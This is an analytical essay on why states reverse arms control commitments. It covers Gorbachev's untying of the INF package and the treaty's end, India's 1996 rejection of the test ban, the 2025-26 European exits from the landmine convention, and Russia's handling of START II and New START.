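Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, the month the talks resumed. In the first round, his negotiators hinted informally that they could carry out an INF agreement without waiting for the other two groups. In Paris that October, Gorbachev said publicly that a separate agreement was possible. At his first summit with Reagan, in Geneva in November, the two leaders called for an "interim accord" on INF missiles.

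On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, starting with American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles in Europe. For the first time Moscow did not demand to keep some SS-20s as compensation for British and French forces, although it wanted London and Paris to promise not to build theirs up. American negotiators could not tell at first whether the European cuts depended on the rest of the plan. Before the negotiating round closed in March, the Soviet side formally declared that the cuts did not depend on agreement about strategic or space weapons.

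According to Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, was the plan's author, and its drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse it. If the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in tanks and troops. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously, and his spokesman Andrei Grachev later said that it let him "trap" his own generals into supporting deep cuts. Reagan liked the goal as well, but nearly every ally and much of his own government opposed it, and his reply in February dealt only with intermediate-range missiles.

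Gorbachev and Reagan met again at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. The Soviets went further than before on intermediate-range missiles, leaving British and French forces out of the count and accepting deep cuts in their own missiles in Asia, or even their elimination. But they tied these concessions to strategic cuts and limits on SDI in a single package. Gorbachev wanted SDI research confined to the laboratory, Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. Reagan called the package "a major step backward" in *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian). He was right on this point, because Moscow had promised only months earlier that an INF deal could stand alone.

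Savranskaya and Blanton attribute the reversal partly to bargaining inside Moscow. The Defence Ministry, which Akhromeyev represented at the summit, would accept eliminating Soviet intermediate-range missiles only as part of a package that restrained SDI.

For long-range missiles, the Soviet link to space defences was an argument about weapons rather than an outside quarrel. By the American estimate for 1980, the Soviet Union had 75 percent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, most of them in fixed silos, compared with 24 percent for the United States. *Negotiating Primacy*, an article on the START talks, describes Moscow's concern that accurate American warheads could destroy many of those silos and that missile defences might then stop the surviving missiles. Cutting the Soviet arsenal while SDI went ahead would make both tasks easier.

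The same reasoning hardly applied to the SS-20. Its targets were in Europe and Asia, so scrapping it would not have reduced the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate against the American mainland. In the INF talks the link to SDI was mostly leverage, and using it hurt the Soviet Union too. Gorbachev described the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes, as "a gun pressed to our temple", and the missiles would stay in place as long as he held back an INF agreement to get concessions on SDI. Carter's advisers had faced the same problem with SALT.

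### Why Gorbachev untied the package

In early February 1987 a delegation from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, visited Moscow. It included Kissinger, Vance and Harold Brown. Members of the group told Akhromeyev that the package would block all progress and that the two sides should negotiate each issue separately. He defended the package. At a forum in Moscow that month, the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, also called for progress on arms control, even if it meant a separate INF agreement.

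On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him a long memorandum arguing for untying the package. The Politburo agreed the next day, and Gorbachev announced the decision on 28 February. The National Security Archive (2019) has published summaries of both the memorandum and the Politburo session, which show the arguments Soviet leaders were making to each other.

Yakovlev wrote mostly about American politics. The right wing was strong in Washington, and the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan. Yakovlev argued that Moscow had to make a large gesture soon if it wanted any arms agreement in Reagan's last two years in office. He also argued that a bold offer on missiles would help in Europe, where the Soviet Union's return to nuclear testing, with the first explosion due on 26 February, would hurt the image of perestroika,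 Gorbachev's programme of domestic reform. He insisted that the concessions would not harm Soviet security, but he did not base his case on security or on SDI.

Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Geneva talks were stuck and that this was the only way to restart them. He wanted to conclude an INF agreement quickly and then move on to strategic weapons. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, repeated the point about testing and European trust. Everyone present spoke in favour, including the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, who later attacked the treaty. Their unanimity is weak evidence of real agreement. The Archive's editors think Gorbachev had probably settled the matter with a smaller group beforehand, and Savranskaya and Blanton report that the military saw the move as giving in to Reagan but did not at first want to oppose the General Secretary openly.

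Economic strain better explains why Gorbachev wanted arms control in general than why he changed his terms in February 1987. The strain was real, and Anatoly Chernyaev, another adviser, wrote in his diary in January 1986 that the country had to be freed from the burden of the arms race. But the economy was also under strain at Reykjavik, when Gorbachev tied the package together, so strain alone can't explain why he untied it four months later. SDI also added little to Soviet spending. Podvig found that most of the Soviet programmes presented as answers to it had existed earlier, and that few went beyond paper research. He also found that moving money from the military to civilian uses did not become prominent in internal discussions until about 1988.

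The argument that SDI could be countered cheaply is the most directly about weapons, although SDI was not the weapon the treaty would ban. Soviet scientists had doubted SDI from the start. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, set up shortly after Reagan's speech, judged that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Gorbachev had this advice well before he acted on it. He told the Politburo in March 1986 to "stop being afraid of SDI", but seven months later he let the Reykjavik summit fail over it.

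Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked the Defence Ministry and the arms industry to speed up work on countermeasures to SDI. The engineers' proposals included missiles that burned out sooner, warheads that could manoeuvre, and weapons to attack SDI's satellites, mostly using proven technology. Podvig thinks these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue reductions. But the plans reached the Defence Council only in July 1987, five months after Soviet leaders stopped tying missile cuts to space defences, so they can't have prompted that decision. They may explain why Soviet leaders did not restore the link. Savranskaya and Blanton report that Gorbachev's circle had lost much of its fear of SDI by early 1987, partly because of scientists like Velikhov and partly because two summits had made the United States seem less threatening.

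A slower change in military thinking also made the SS-20 easier to give up. General Staff studies of 1968 and 1972 had found that an army could not advance even 50 km a day across a nuclear battlefield, when Soviet doctrine required 150 km, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation. Soviet planners came to see that nuclear war in Europe would cancel their advantage in conventional forces. According to Kataev, a few party secretaries and the defence minister had decided to build the SS-20 without expert advice, under pressure from the design bureaus and factories. The missile's military value was therefore doubtful long before 1987, which helps explain why the generals could accept a treaty, but not why it came that year.

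The changes between October and February were mostly political. Reagan was weaker and had less time left, and Moscow was ending its pause in testing. Gorbachev and his advisers talked about domestic reform, European opinion and the American political calendar, all of which lie outside the missiles themselves. Under the definitions used here, the untying was a linkage reversal, this time towards an agreement, although the outside interest was largely another arms treaty. Gorbachev hoped that a quick success would lead to a 50 percent cut in strategic weapons before Reagan left office. He kept the link to space defences for those weapons, and as late as 28 October 1987 he was asking Reagan for a ten-year promise not to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences like SDI.

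### From the announcement to the treaty

Untying the package removed one obstacle but exposed several others. In late March Moscow proposed inspections at any time and in any place, which was more than Washington was willing to accept. In April Shultz pressed at the Kremlin to include missiles with ranges down to 500 km.

A separate dispute nearly stopped Shultz's visit. American investigators suspected Marine guards at the US embassy in Moscow of spying, in a case that later turned out to rest on coerced confessions, and the Senate passed a resolution urging Shultz to stay at home. Reagan sent him anyway, with a two-page letter to Gorbachev that barely mentioned the affair, instead of the ten-page draft his staff had prepared. Soviet troops were also still fighting in Afghanistan, the war that had ended the Senate debate on SALT II. Washington now kept arms control separate from the war,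 which it had refused to do in 1980.

In Moscow, Shultz insisted that the treaty include the Oka, a new Soviet missile that NATO called the SS-23. Gorbachev agreed, even though the Soviets had tested it only to 400 km, below the proposed minimum range. Akhromeyev normally attended such meetings, but he arrived after Gorbachev had conceded, and nobody told him. Sokolov called the decision a "state crime". In May a West German amateur pilot, Mathias Rust, flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed in central Moscow. This gave Gorbachev a reason to dismiss Sokolov and other senior officers who opposed the treaty.

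The Oka concession was somewhat less generous than the generals later claimed. Savranskaya and Blanton cite an October 1987 paper for the Soviet body that managed arms control. In it, officials noted that a modified version of the missile could fly up to 600 km and advised against telling the Americans. A missile with that range fell under the treaty.

West Germany owned Pershing IA missiles with American warheads, and the United States refused to negotiate over an ally's weapons. On 26 August 1987, after a private appeal from Reagan, Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap them once the American and Soviet missiles were gone. By then Gorbachev had agreed to eliminate both classes of missile in Asia as well as in Europe.

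Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, nuclear or not. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. According to the Office of the Historian's *Milestones*, it was the first treaty to require the two countries to destroy existing weapons rather than limit future ones, and it introduced intrusive inspections. Gorbachev had wanted a quick strategic treaty in return, but he and Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, did not sign START until 1991.

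### American pressure or Soviet choice

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency credited American persistence and allied unity. Some later writers went further and argued that the Pershing II compelled Moscow to sign. Woolf disputes this, pointing out that the Soviet Union first responded to the missiles by walking out of the talks. She thinks the arrival of a leader who wanted to transform his country mattered at least as much. *Elusive Equality* (Vigil, 2014) stresses new ideas and Gorbachev's personal relationships, which led him to give up the Soviet insistence on nuclear equality.

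Each side can explain a different part of what happened. Before November 1983 Moscow had no reason to trade away its SS-20s, because it hoped that protest in Western Europe would stop NATO's missiles without any Soviet concession. It accepted zero only after the missiles had arrived and Washington had declined to remove them. The agency is right that without them there would probably have been no such treaty. But Moscow also responded to them by starting more than ten new SS-20 bases in the year after the walkout, its highest annual figure. When it returned to the talks in March 1985, its terms had hardly changed. Andropov, Chernenko and Gorbachev all faced the same missiles, but only Gorbachev offered zero.

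The claim that SDI forced the Soviets to give in is weaker. Podvig found no sign that they ever considered trading strategic forces for limits on SDI, and he concludes that the programme slowed arms control by giving Moscow something to insist on. Reagan's refusal to bargain over SDI did matter, because Gorbachev had offered very large concessions at Reykjavik in exchange for limits on it and got nothing. He could have learned from that failure without fearing the weapon itself. The records are incomplete because the General Staff's archives remain closed, and officers may have made military arguments there that never reached the Politburo's notes.

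### How the treaty ended

The treaty ended on 2 August 2019 for reasons that did not involve SDI. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, at ranges the treaty banned. Russia denied it, put the missile's range at 480 km, and accused the United States of its own breaches, including missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles. President Trump announced in October 2018 that he would withdraw. He cited Russian cheating and also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the same weapons. Admiral Harry Harris, then the US commander in the Pacific, had told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China were a party. The United States gave the six months' notice that the withdrawal clause required.

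Both of Trump's reasons, Russia's compliance and the military balance in Asia, concerned the weapon itself. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 could have served as an outside reason to leave the treaty, but President Obama kept the United States in it and tried to bring Russia back into compliance. The missile dispute is hard to treat as a pretext, because it lasted through two administrations and the NATO allies backed the American finding of a violation. China's missiles may have made Washington less interested in repairing the treaty.

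Russia then said that it would not deploy such missiles in any region until the United States did. On 4 August 2025 its foreign ministry announced that it no longer considered itself bound by this restraint. The ministry cited American launchers in Europe and the Pacific, and the United States had sent one to the Philippines in 2024. Russia's restraint was already weakening, as it had fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. The announcement came three days after Trump said he was moving two submarines in response to threats from Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, during an argument over Ukraine. That argument may have determined the date of the announcement, but the missiles on both sides predated it.

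## Reversals in which the weapon mattered: India's refusal of the test ban and the landmine withdrawals

The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over the missiles it banned. The weapon was also the main issue when India refused the nuclear test ban in 1996 and when five European states left the landmine ban in 2025 and 2026, although the governments gave other reasons. India said it refused because the nuclear powers would not promise to disarm, and the European states cited Russia's war in Ukraine.

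### India and the test ban, 1954 to 1996

On 2 April 1954, a month after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test reached a Japanese trawler, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear testing. Indian governments kept asking for a ban for the next four decades (Mistry 1998, *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*), even after India set off a nuclear device underground in May 1974 and called it a peaceful explosion.

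In December 1993 India joined the United States and more than 100 other countries in sponsoring a UN resolution for a comprehensive test-ban treaty. Talks opened the next month at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that decides by consensus. India's requests in 1994 were mostly technical. It wanted a permanent ban on every nuclear explosion, however small, and access to the verification data for all members. It also said that certain "key" countries had to be in the treaty from the outset. Mistry takes this as a sign that India expected to join, since India was plainly one of those countries. Indian diplomats also talked about nuclear disarmament, but they did not make it a condition of India's signature.

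India hardened its terms for the test ban after May 1995, when the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) extended it indefinitely. The NPT lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. India had stayed out since 1968 because it considered this discriminatory. The members also set a goal of finishing the test ban by 1996 but set no date for eliminating nuclear weapons. China tested a bomb within days, and France resumed testing that September.

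In January 1996 India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, asked for treaty language tying the test ban to the elimination of all nuclear weapons "in a time-bound framework". According to the Acronym Institute, India submitted three working papers on the subject in the first week of the session. John Holum, head of the American arms control agency, answered that the threat to the ban "masquerades as even deeper devotion to arms control". He did not name India, but Outlook India thought the target was obvious.

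India also wanted to ban subcritical tests, in which scientists use explosives to compress nuclear material without starting a chain reaction. Countries with data from many past explosions can use these tests and computer simulation to maintain their weapons and perhaps improve them. India had asked in 1993 for an "effective and verifiable" treaty, yet nobody could reliably check a ban on laboratory work. Mistry reports that Indian negotiators saw it differently. They felt that the talks had lost the balance between what the treaty covered and what inspectors could verify, and that their team was too small to argue over both.

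On 20 June 1996 Ghose told the conference that India could not subscribe to the treaty "in its present form". She said it was not conceived as a step towards universal disarmament and was not in India's national security interest. She added that countries around India, meaning China and Pakistan, were continuing their weapons programmes, and that India could not accept restraints on its own capability while others refused to give theirs up. Three months earlier, India had told the same body that it did not think acquiring nuclear weapons was essential to its security.

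### The clause that named India

India complained most loudly about the rule for the treaty's entry into force, but that complaint arose mostly after India had refused the treaty. Under the draft being negotiated in June, the treaty would take effect once 37 states that hosted certain monitoring facilities, including India, had ratified it. On 26 June India withdrew its stations from the monitoring network, which would have let the treaty take effect without it. Two days later the chairman produced a new draft that instead required ratification by 44 states with nuclear reactors, again including India. Britain, Russia, China and Pakistan had insisted that every country able to test should have to join, while most members of the conference preferred a more flexible rule.

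India argued that the clause violated its sovereignty and might expose it to sanctions. The chairman replied that the clause placed no legal duties on a state that stayed out. Warren Christopher, the US secretary of state, offered to confirm in writing that Washington did not read it as permitting sanctions. Inder Gujral, India's foreign minister, answered that one country's assurance could not settle a problem in a multilateral treaty. He also complained that the negotiators had reopened their supposedly final text to satisfy China on inspections but would not do the same for India.

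In August India blocked the text in Geneva. On 20 August Ghose said India would not agree to the conference forwarding the treaty to the General Assembly in any form, according to a United Nations press release (1996). Australia then took the text to the Assembly itself, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Bhutan and Libya voted with India.

India told the Assembly that it would have let the treaty go forward, without signing it, if the sponsors had dropped the clause. The order of events makes this believable. India refused to sign on 20 June, tried to step aside on 26 June, and began its campaign to stop the text only after 28 June. The clause therefore explains why India vetoed the text, but not why it refused to sign. The sponsors wanted to bring India in, but they turned a country that was about to stand aside into an opponent of the treaty, which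 has still not entered into force.

### Disarmament, or the option to test

Evidence that India wanted to keep the option to test predates its refusal of the ban. In December 1995 the New York Times reported that India was preparing a nuclear explosion. The government denied it, but there was activity in the Rajasthan desert around the site of the 1974 test. Mistry thinks fear of sanctions was one reason no test followed. In Geneva that January, Ghose joked about the rumours, calling 1996 "a testing time for all of us". In August Stephen Ledogar, the American negotiator, said that India opposed the ban only to preserve its nuclear option (RFE/RL 1996). Ledogar was India's opponent in the talks, which gave him a strong motive to describe its position that way.

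India tested on 11 and 13 May 1998 and immediately said it would consider adhering to some of the treaty's undertakings. In September, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee told the UN that India was ready to bring talks on joining to a "successful conclusion", although the nuclear powers had still not conceded a timetable for disarmament. India's announcement of 11 May also said that the explosions would help its scientists develop computer simulation, with subcritical experiments if necessary. In August 1996, India had warned that these techniques would produce a new generation of nuclear weapons and had wanted the treaty to ban them.

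India's 1998 nuclear tests do not by themselves show why it refused the treaty in 1996. A different government ordered the tests. Vajpayee's Bharatiya Janata Party had campaigned on bringing nuclear weapons into service, and Mistry found that the officials and analysts who had led the resistance to the treaty played little part in the decision to test. India's demand for disarmament was also long-standing. Prime Minister Morarji Desai had proposed a ten-year programme of nuclear reductions in 1978, and Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi a fuller plan in 1988. India was also less rigid in 1996 than its slogans suggested. Ghose said in August that it was asking for a commitment, not a fixed schedule. Ten days later Prakash Shah, its representative in New York, said that India would still negotiate a treaty linked to disarmament, according to a United Nations briefing (1996).

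Mistry gives the most weight to domestic politics. India's elections in April and May 1996 produced a weak minority coalition, which took office three weeks before the refusal. No party supported the treaty. He thinks India could have signed if negotiators had finished the text in 1994 or early 1995, when the government was stronger and had no election to face. This explains the timing well, but the parties were competing to defend India's freedom to build the bomb. In polls from 1995 and 1996, between 50 and 60 percent of urban Indians supported a nuclear test.

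Judged by the four questions used for the earlier cases, the weapon's value to India had fairly clearly changed, though not mainly because India was in more danger. Mistry argues that India faced no serious threat from China in the mid-1990s, since the two countries had agreed in 1993 to respect the line that divided them and Beijing had promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Vajpayee saw more danger, and in a letter to President Bill Clinton after the tests he cited the unresolved border and China's help to Pakistan's weapons programme. Whatever the size of the threat, India had tested only one device before 1998 and the treaty would have barred further tests, so the option to test was worth more in 1996, when it was about to disappear, than in 1994.

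The NPT extension came shortly before India's terms hardened, and it was a new kind of event. But it was also about nuclear weapons, so it hardly counts as the outside quarrel that a linkage reversal requires. There is little evidence from internal papers, because Mistry had to work mainly from public statements and the press. The remaining question is whether India's position returned when its grievance eased. India softened towards the treaty in 1998, after carrying out its nuclear tests, although nobody had met its demand.

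India's case shows how a government can protect its weapons option by linking a treaty to a demand that others are certain to refuse, then blaming them for the result. One way to tell whether such a demand is sincere is to look at other countries that made the same complaint. Colombia and Canada both said the text was too weak on disarmament, but they supported it. By July 1998, 41 of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect had signed it. The other three, India, Pakistan and North Korea, all had weapons programmes. India may well have meant what it said about disarmament, but even then its complaint was about an unequal balance of nuclear forces, so the reversal counts as weapon-driven either way.

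### Five states leave the landmine ban

Anti-personnel mines explode when a person steps on them or comes close. Members of the 1997 Ottawa Convention promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer them. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), citing the annual Landmine Monitor, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. The United States, China and Russia never joined. Estonia joined in 2004, and Finland and Poland only in 2012.

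Before the landmine withdrawals, Lithuania left a similar treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Its parliament voted to leave in July 2024, and the exit took effect in March 2025 after six months' notice. No country had left that convention before. The government argued that Russia was using such weapons in Ukraine and that a small country on Russia's border should not rule them out in advance.

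Early in 2025 Lithuania's defence ministry proposed leaving the landmine convention too. The president's defence council wanted to consult allies and neighbours before deciding, according to the Lieber Institute's *Leaving Ottawa*. On 18 March the defence ministers of Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal, and Finland soon followed.

| State | Parliament | Notice to the UN | Exit took effect |
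|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 16 April 2025: 66 for, 14 against, 2 abstentions | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 8 May 2025: 107 for, none against, 3 abstentions | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | Approved in June 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Approved in June 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Approved in June 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

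The Latvian count comes from The Baltic Times' *Saeima supports Latvia's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025), which also reports that all 14 opponents belonged to two parties, For Stability and Latvia First. LRT's *Lithuanian parliament votes overwhelmingly to leave landmine ban treaty* (2025) reports that several members of two Lithuanian parties were present but did not vote.

All five governments gave military reasons. Estonia wrote that the security of its region had deteriorated since it joined the treaty, and that it expected anti-personnel mines, used together with other weapons, to help restrict an invading force (United Nations, *Estonia*, 2025). Poland wrote that hostile states could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint" (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025). Finland wrote that it had to be ready for long and large-scale warfare, and that leaving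 would let it bring the mines back (United Nations, *Finland*, 2025).

The five states withdrew because the war in Ukraine taught them that a Russian ground invasion was possible and that mines might slow it down. They were not punishing Moscow, which had never joined the treaty and lost nothing when they left. Carter's response to the invasion of Afghanistan, by contrast, was linkage. He treated the invasion as conduct that made it impossible to go on with SALT II, although it had not changed what the treaty's limits were worth.

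Their later conduct fits what they said. In July 2025 officials told Reuters that Lithuania and Finland would start making the mines the following year (*Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty*, 2025). The timing fits too, because a gesture of anger at Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 or its full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 would have come much earlier than 2025. Nobody yet knows whether the five would rejoin the treaty if the threat from Russia receded.

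### Leaving before the war starts

Under Article 20 of the landmine convention, a withdrawal takes effect six months after the UN receives notice. If the departing state is in an armed conflict when the six months run out, it remains bound until the conflict ends. If Russia had attacked Estonia in November 2025, five months after the Estonian notice, Estonia would have had to fight without anti-personnel mines or break the treaty.

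The rule keeps the ban in place during wars, when armies are most tempted to lay mines and civilians are most exposed to them. It also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave early, because it cannot leave during a war. This reasoning appears in none of the official notes, but the five governments were almost certainly aware of it, since they were at peace and could still lawfully withdraw.

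President Volodymyr Zelensky announced on 29 June 2025 that Ukraine would withdraw from the landmine convention, but a notice of withdrawal would have had no effect until the fighting stopped. The government chose suspension instead. Parliament approved, with 299 votes, a suspension that lasts until Russia's aggression has completely ended (Bereziuk, *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*). The notice that Ukraine sent to the UN on 18 July was one sentence long and gave no reasons beyond a reference to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, *Ukraine*, 2025).

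The Ukrainian law was more specific. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that it relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which allows a state to leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. But the landmine ban's drafters did foresee war. They wrote "under any circumstances" into the main promise and a rule about armed conflict into the withdrawal clause. Ukraine's practical case is stronger. Its foreign ministry argues that Russia's mass use of mines gives the aggressor an asymmetric advantage, and Russia is under no treaty duty to stop.

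Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, Norway and Colombia sent the UN formal objections. In December 2025 the members affirmed in Geneva that the convention does not allow suspension, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report*. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports the objectors' fear that, if suspension were allowed, governments could drop a humanitarian treaty's duties in wartime, when those duties were meant to apply.

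The ruling did not change what happened at the front. Mine Action Review's *Ukraine* reports that, as of August 2026, Ukraine had not reversed its decision and was still using, making and stockpiling the mines. It calls these the most serious violations in the convention's history. It also reports that Ukraine had not given notice of withdrawal, so the country remains legally bound by the convention. The same organisation says that Russia uses mines on a far greater scale. The members asked Ukraine to keep talking to them and imposed no penalty.

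### The objections and the replies

The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued since the 1990s that the limited military use of these mines does not outweigh the harm they do to civilians. Human Rights Watch (2025) said the five withdrawals put civilians at unnecessary risk. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, accepted that Russia's neighbours had legitimate fears but objected that the mines harm people indiscriminately. Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. At least 84 percent of them were civilians.

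At the Geneva meeting the members "noted with regret" that the five were leaving and called it a setback, but acknowledged that each had a sovereign right to leave under Article 20. The departing governments did not dispute the humanitarian case. Estonia called its decision limited and proportionate and promised to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians. Poland said it was changing its means of defence but not its values. Finland promised to keep supporting the convention's humanitarian aims (Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland, *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, 2025).

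The main disagreement is over whether an army can use mines without the usual harm to civilians, and whether mines would do much to stop an invasion. Careful marking and mapping can reduce the danger on a prepared border, but records are harder to keep in a war of movement, and the mines stay live after the soldiers have gone.

The damage to the convention has been limited so far. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, describes the five exits as the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, but 162 members remain. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, the first new members since 2017. Fear of Russia made withdrawal more likely but not inevitable. Norway also borders Russia, yet it stayed in and objected to Ukraine's suspension.

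### What the two cases share

In both cases a threat made the weapon more valuable to the governments, and they gave up the commitment that stood in the way. This is clearest for Russia's neighbours, because the invasion of Ukraine was a new and very large event. India's fears of China and Pakistan were older and, if Mistry is right, partly exaggerated for voters. They mattered more in 1996 because the test ban would have ruled out one of India's possible responses to them.

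The governments also used the freedom they had kept or regained. India tested within two years of its refusal, and Finland and Lithuania were planning production before their withdrawals were complete. But after Carter shelved SALT II over Afghanistan, the United States went on observing most of the treaty's limits for six years. A state's handling of a weapon after it rejects a limit may be better evidence of its motives than its official explanation.

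India was much less open about the weapon than Poland or Finland. It had campaigned for a test ban and for nuclear disarmament for four decades, so admitting that it wanted to keep the option of testing would have been embarrassing. Poland and Finland were leaving the landmine treaty under a clause that requires a departing state to explain its reasons, and they could point to a threat that their allies recognised.

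A deal with other governments can sometimes hold a state to a limit despite such a threat. Mistry compares India with Ukraine, which inherited Soviet nuclear weapons and had a nationalist movement that wanted to keep them. Western governments gave Ukraine security promises and hundreds of millions of dollars in aid, and Russia forgave debts and gave assurances about Ukraine's territory. Ukraine's parliament approved joining the NPT in November 1994. Nobody offered India a comparable package, though India had not asked for one. Governments offered similar deals in the future will know that Russia broke its assurances twenty years later by seizing Crimea.

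## Russia, START II and New START: strategic treaties caught in other conflicts, 1998 to 2026

Russia's invasion of Ukraine led five European states to leave the landmine ban. In February 2023 Russia itself stopped carrying out part of New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, and gave American support for Ukraine as a main reason. Russian deputies had similarly held up an earlier treaty, START II, in the 1990s over American bombing of Iraq and Yugoslavia.

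### START II and the air strikes of 1998 and 1999

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993. It limited each country to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Yeltsin submitted it to the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, in June 1995, and the US Senate approved it in January 1996. Duma deputies objected to some of its terms and to NATO enlargement, as Cerniello reported in *Duma Drafts Resolution Then Postpones Vote on START II*. In February 1997 a coalition under the Communist leader Gennady Zyuganov vowed to block the treaty if NATO admitted new members from Eastern and Central Europe. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Start II Ratification*, opposition leaders later also objected to American policy on Iraq and a possible NATO intervention in Kosovo.

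Most commentators expected the Duma to approve START II in a vote on 18 or 25 December 1998, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *START Vote Delayed Over Iraq* (1998). On 16 December the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes on Iraq, and the Duma put off the vote. In *Don't Stop START II*, an editorial written soon afterwards, Keeny blamed both the bombing and American statements about building a national missile defence.

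The Duma tried again on 16 March 1999, when it sent Yeltsin a draft ratification bill. He formally submitted it on 22 March, and two days later NATO began bombing Yugoslavia. The Arms Control Association reported that the Duma then passed a 16-point resolution condemning the campaign and asking the government to "temporarily revoke" the bill.

Both postponements were cases of domestic linkage. Yeltsin's government wanted the treaty, and according to the Jamestown Foundation, successive defence ministers had argued that Russia could not afford a larger force. But Communist and nationalist deputies used the vote as leverage in whatever dispute Russia had with Washington at the time. Yeltsin was what Putnam calls an involuntary defector, a leader who wants an agreement but cannot get it ratified at home.

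The air strikes explain why the Duma missed two particular dates, but not why it took nearly five years to approve the treaty. It postponed the vote again on 8 December 1999, six months after the bombing of Yugoslavia had ended. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Postpones START II Vote Again* reports that the treaty still lacked support and that the Communists, who held 35 percent of the seats, said it undermined Russian security. Elections later that month left them with fewer seats, and in March 2000 voters made Vladimir Putin president. On 14 April the Duma approved START II by 288 votes to 131, with 4 abstentions, and five days later the upper house approved it by 122 to 15, according to the Acronym Institute. The anger over Yugoslavia had cooled by then, but the balance of votes had also shifted.

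### Missile defence ends START II

Article 9 of the Duma's ratification law barred Russia from exchanging the final documents, and so bringing START II into force, until the US Senate had approved a set of 1997 agreements on the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. These agreements named Russia and three other former Soviet republics as parties to the treaty and separated permitted defences from forbidden ones. The Senate was unlikely to approve them. Jesse Helms, who chaired its Foreign Relations Committee, announced that spring that the committee would consider no arms control agreement with Russia before the November elections.

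The law also made Russia's compliance with START II conditional on continued American compliance with the ABM Treaty itself. Deputies argued that American defences would undermine Russia's deterrent, especially once Russia had scrapped its multiple-warhead land missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma*. Moscow had made much the same argument about Reagan's space defences. The argument is militarily sound, because a missile with several warheads is a cheap way to overwhelm interceptors.

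On 13 June 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty in order to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited. The next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which had never entered into force. The end of START II was weapon-driven, and it was barely a reversal, since a Russian law passed two years earlier had made adherence conditional on the United States staying in the ABM Treaty. Russia was still willing to accept some limits. Three weeks earlier, Putin and President George W. Bush had signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, which set lower warhead ceilings than START II but let Russia keep its multiple-warhead missiles.

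### What New START required

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. It gave each side seven years to get down to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and a total of 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

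Satellite images can show silos, submarines and bombers, but not how many warheads a missile carries. For that, the treaty relied on declarations and spot checks, which the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes. Twice a year each side declared its totals, including the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Inspectors could then visit a base, where the host had to declare how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and pick one missile to count for themselves. They could check up to ten missiles a year, so a false declaration carried some risk of exposure.

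Each side also had to notify the other when a missile entered or left deployment. They exchanged data from up to five missile test flights a year, and a Bilateral Consultative Commission was to meet at least twice a year to deal with problems. On 3 February 2021 the two governments extended the treaty by five years, to 5 February 2026, which was the only extension the text allowed.

### From paused inspections to suspension

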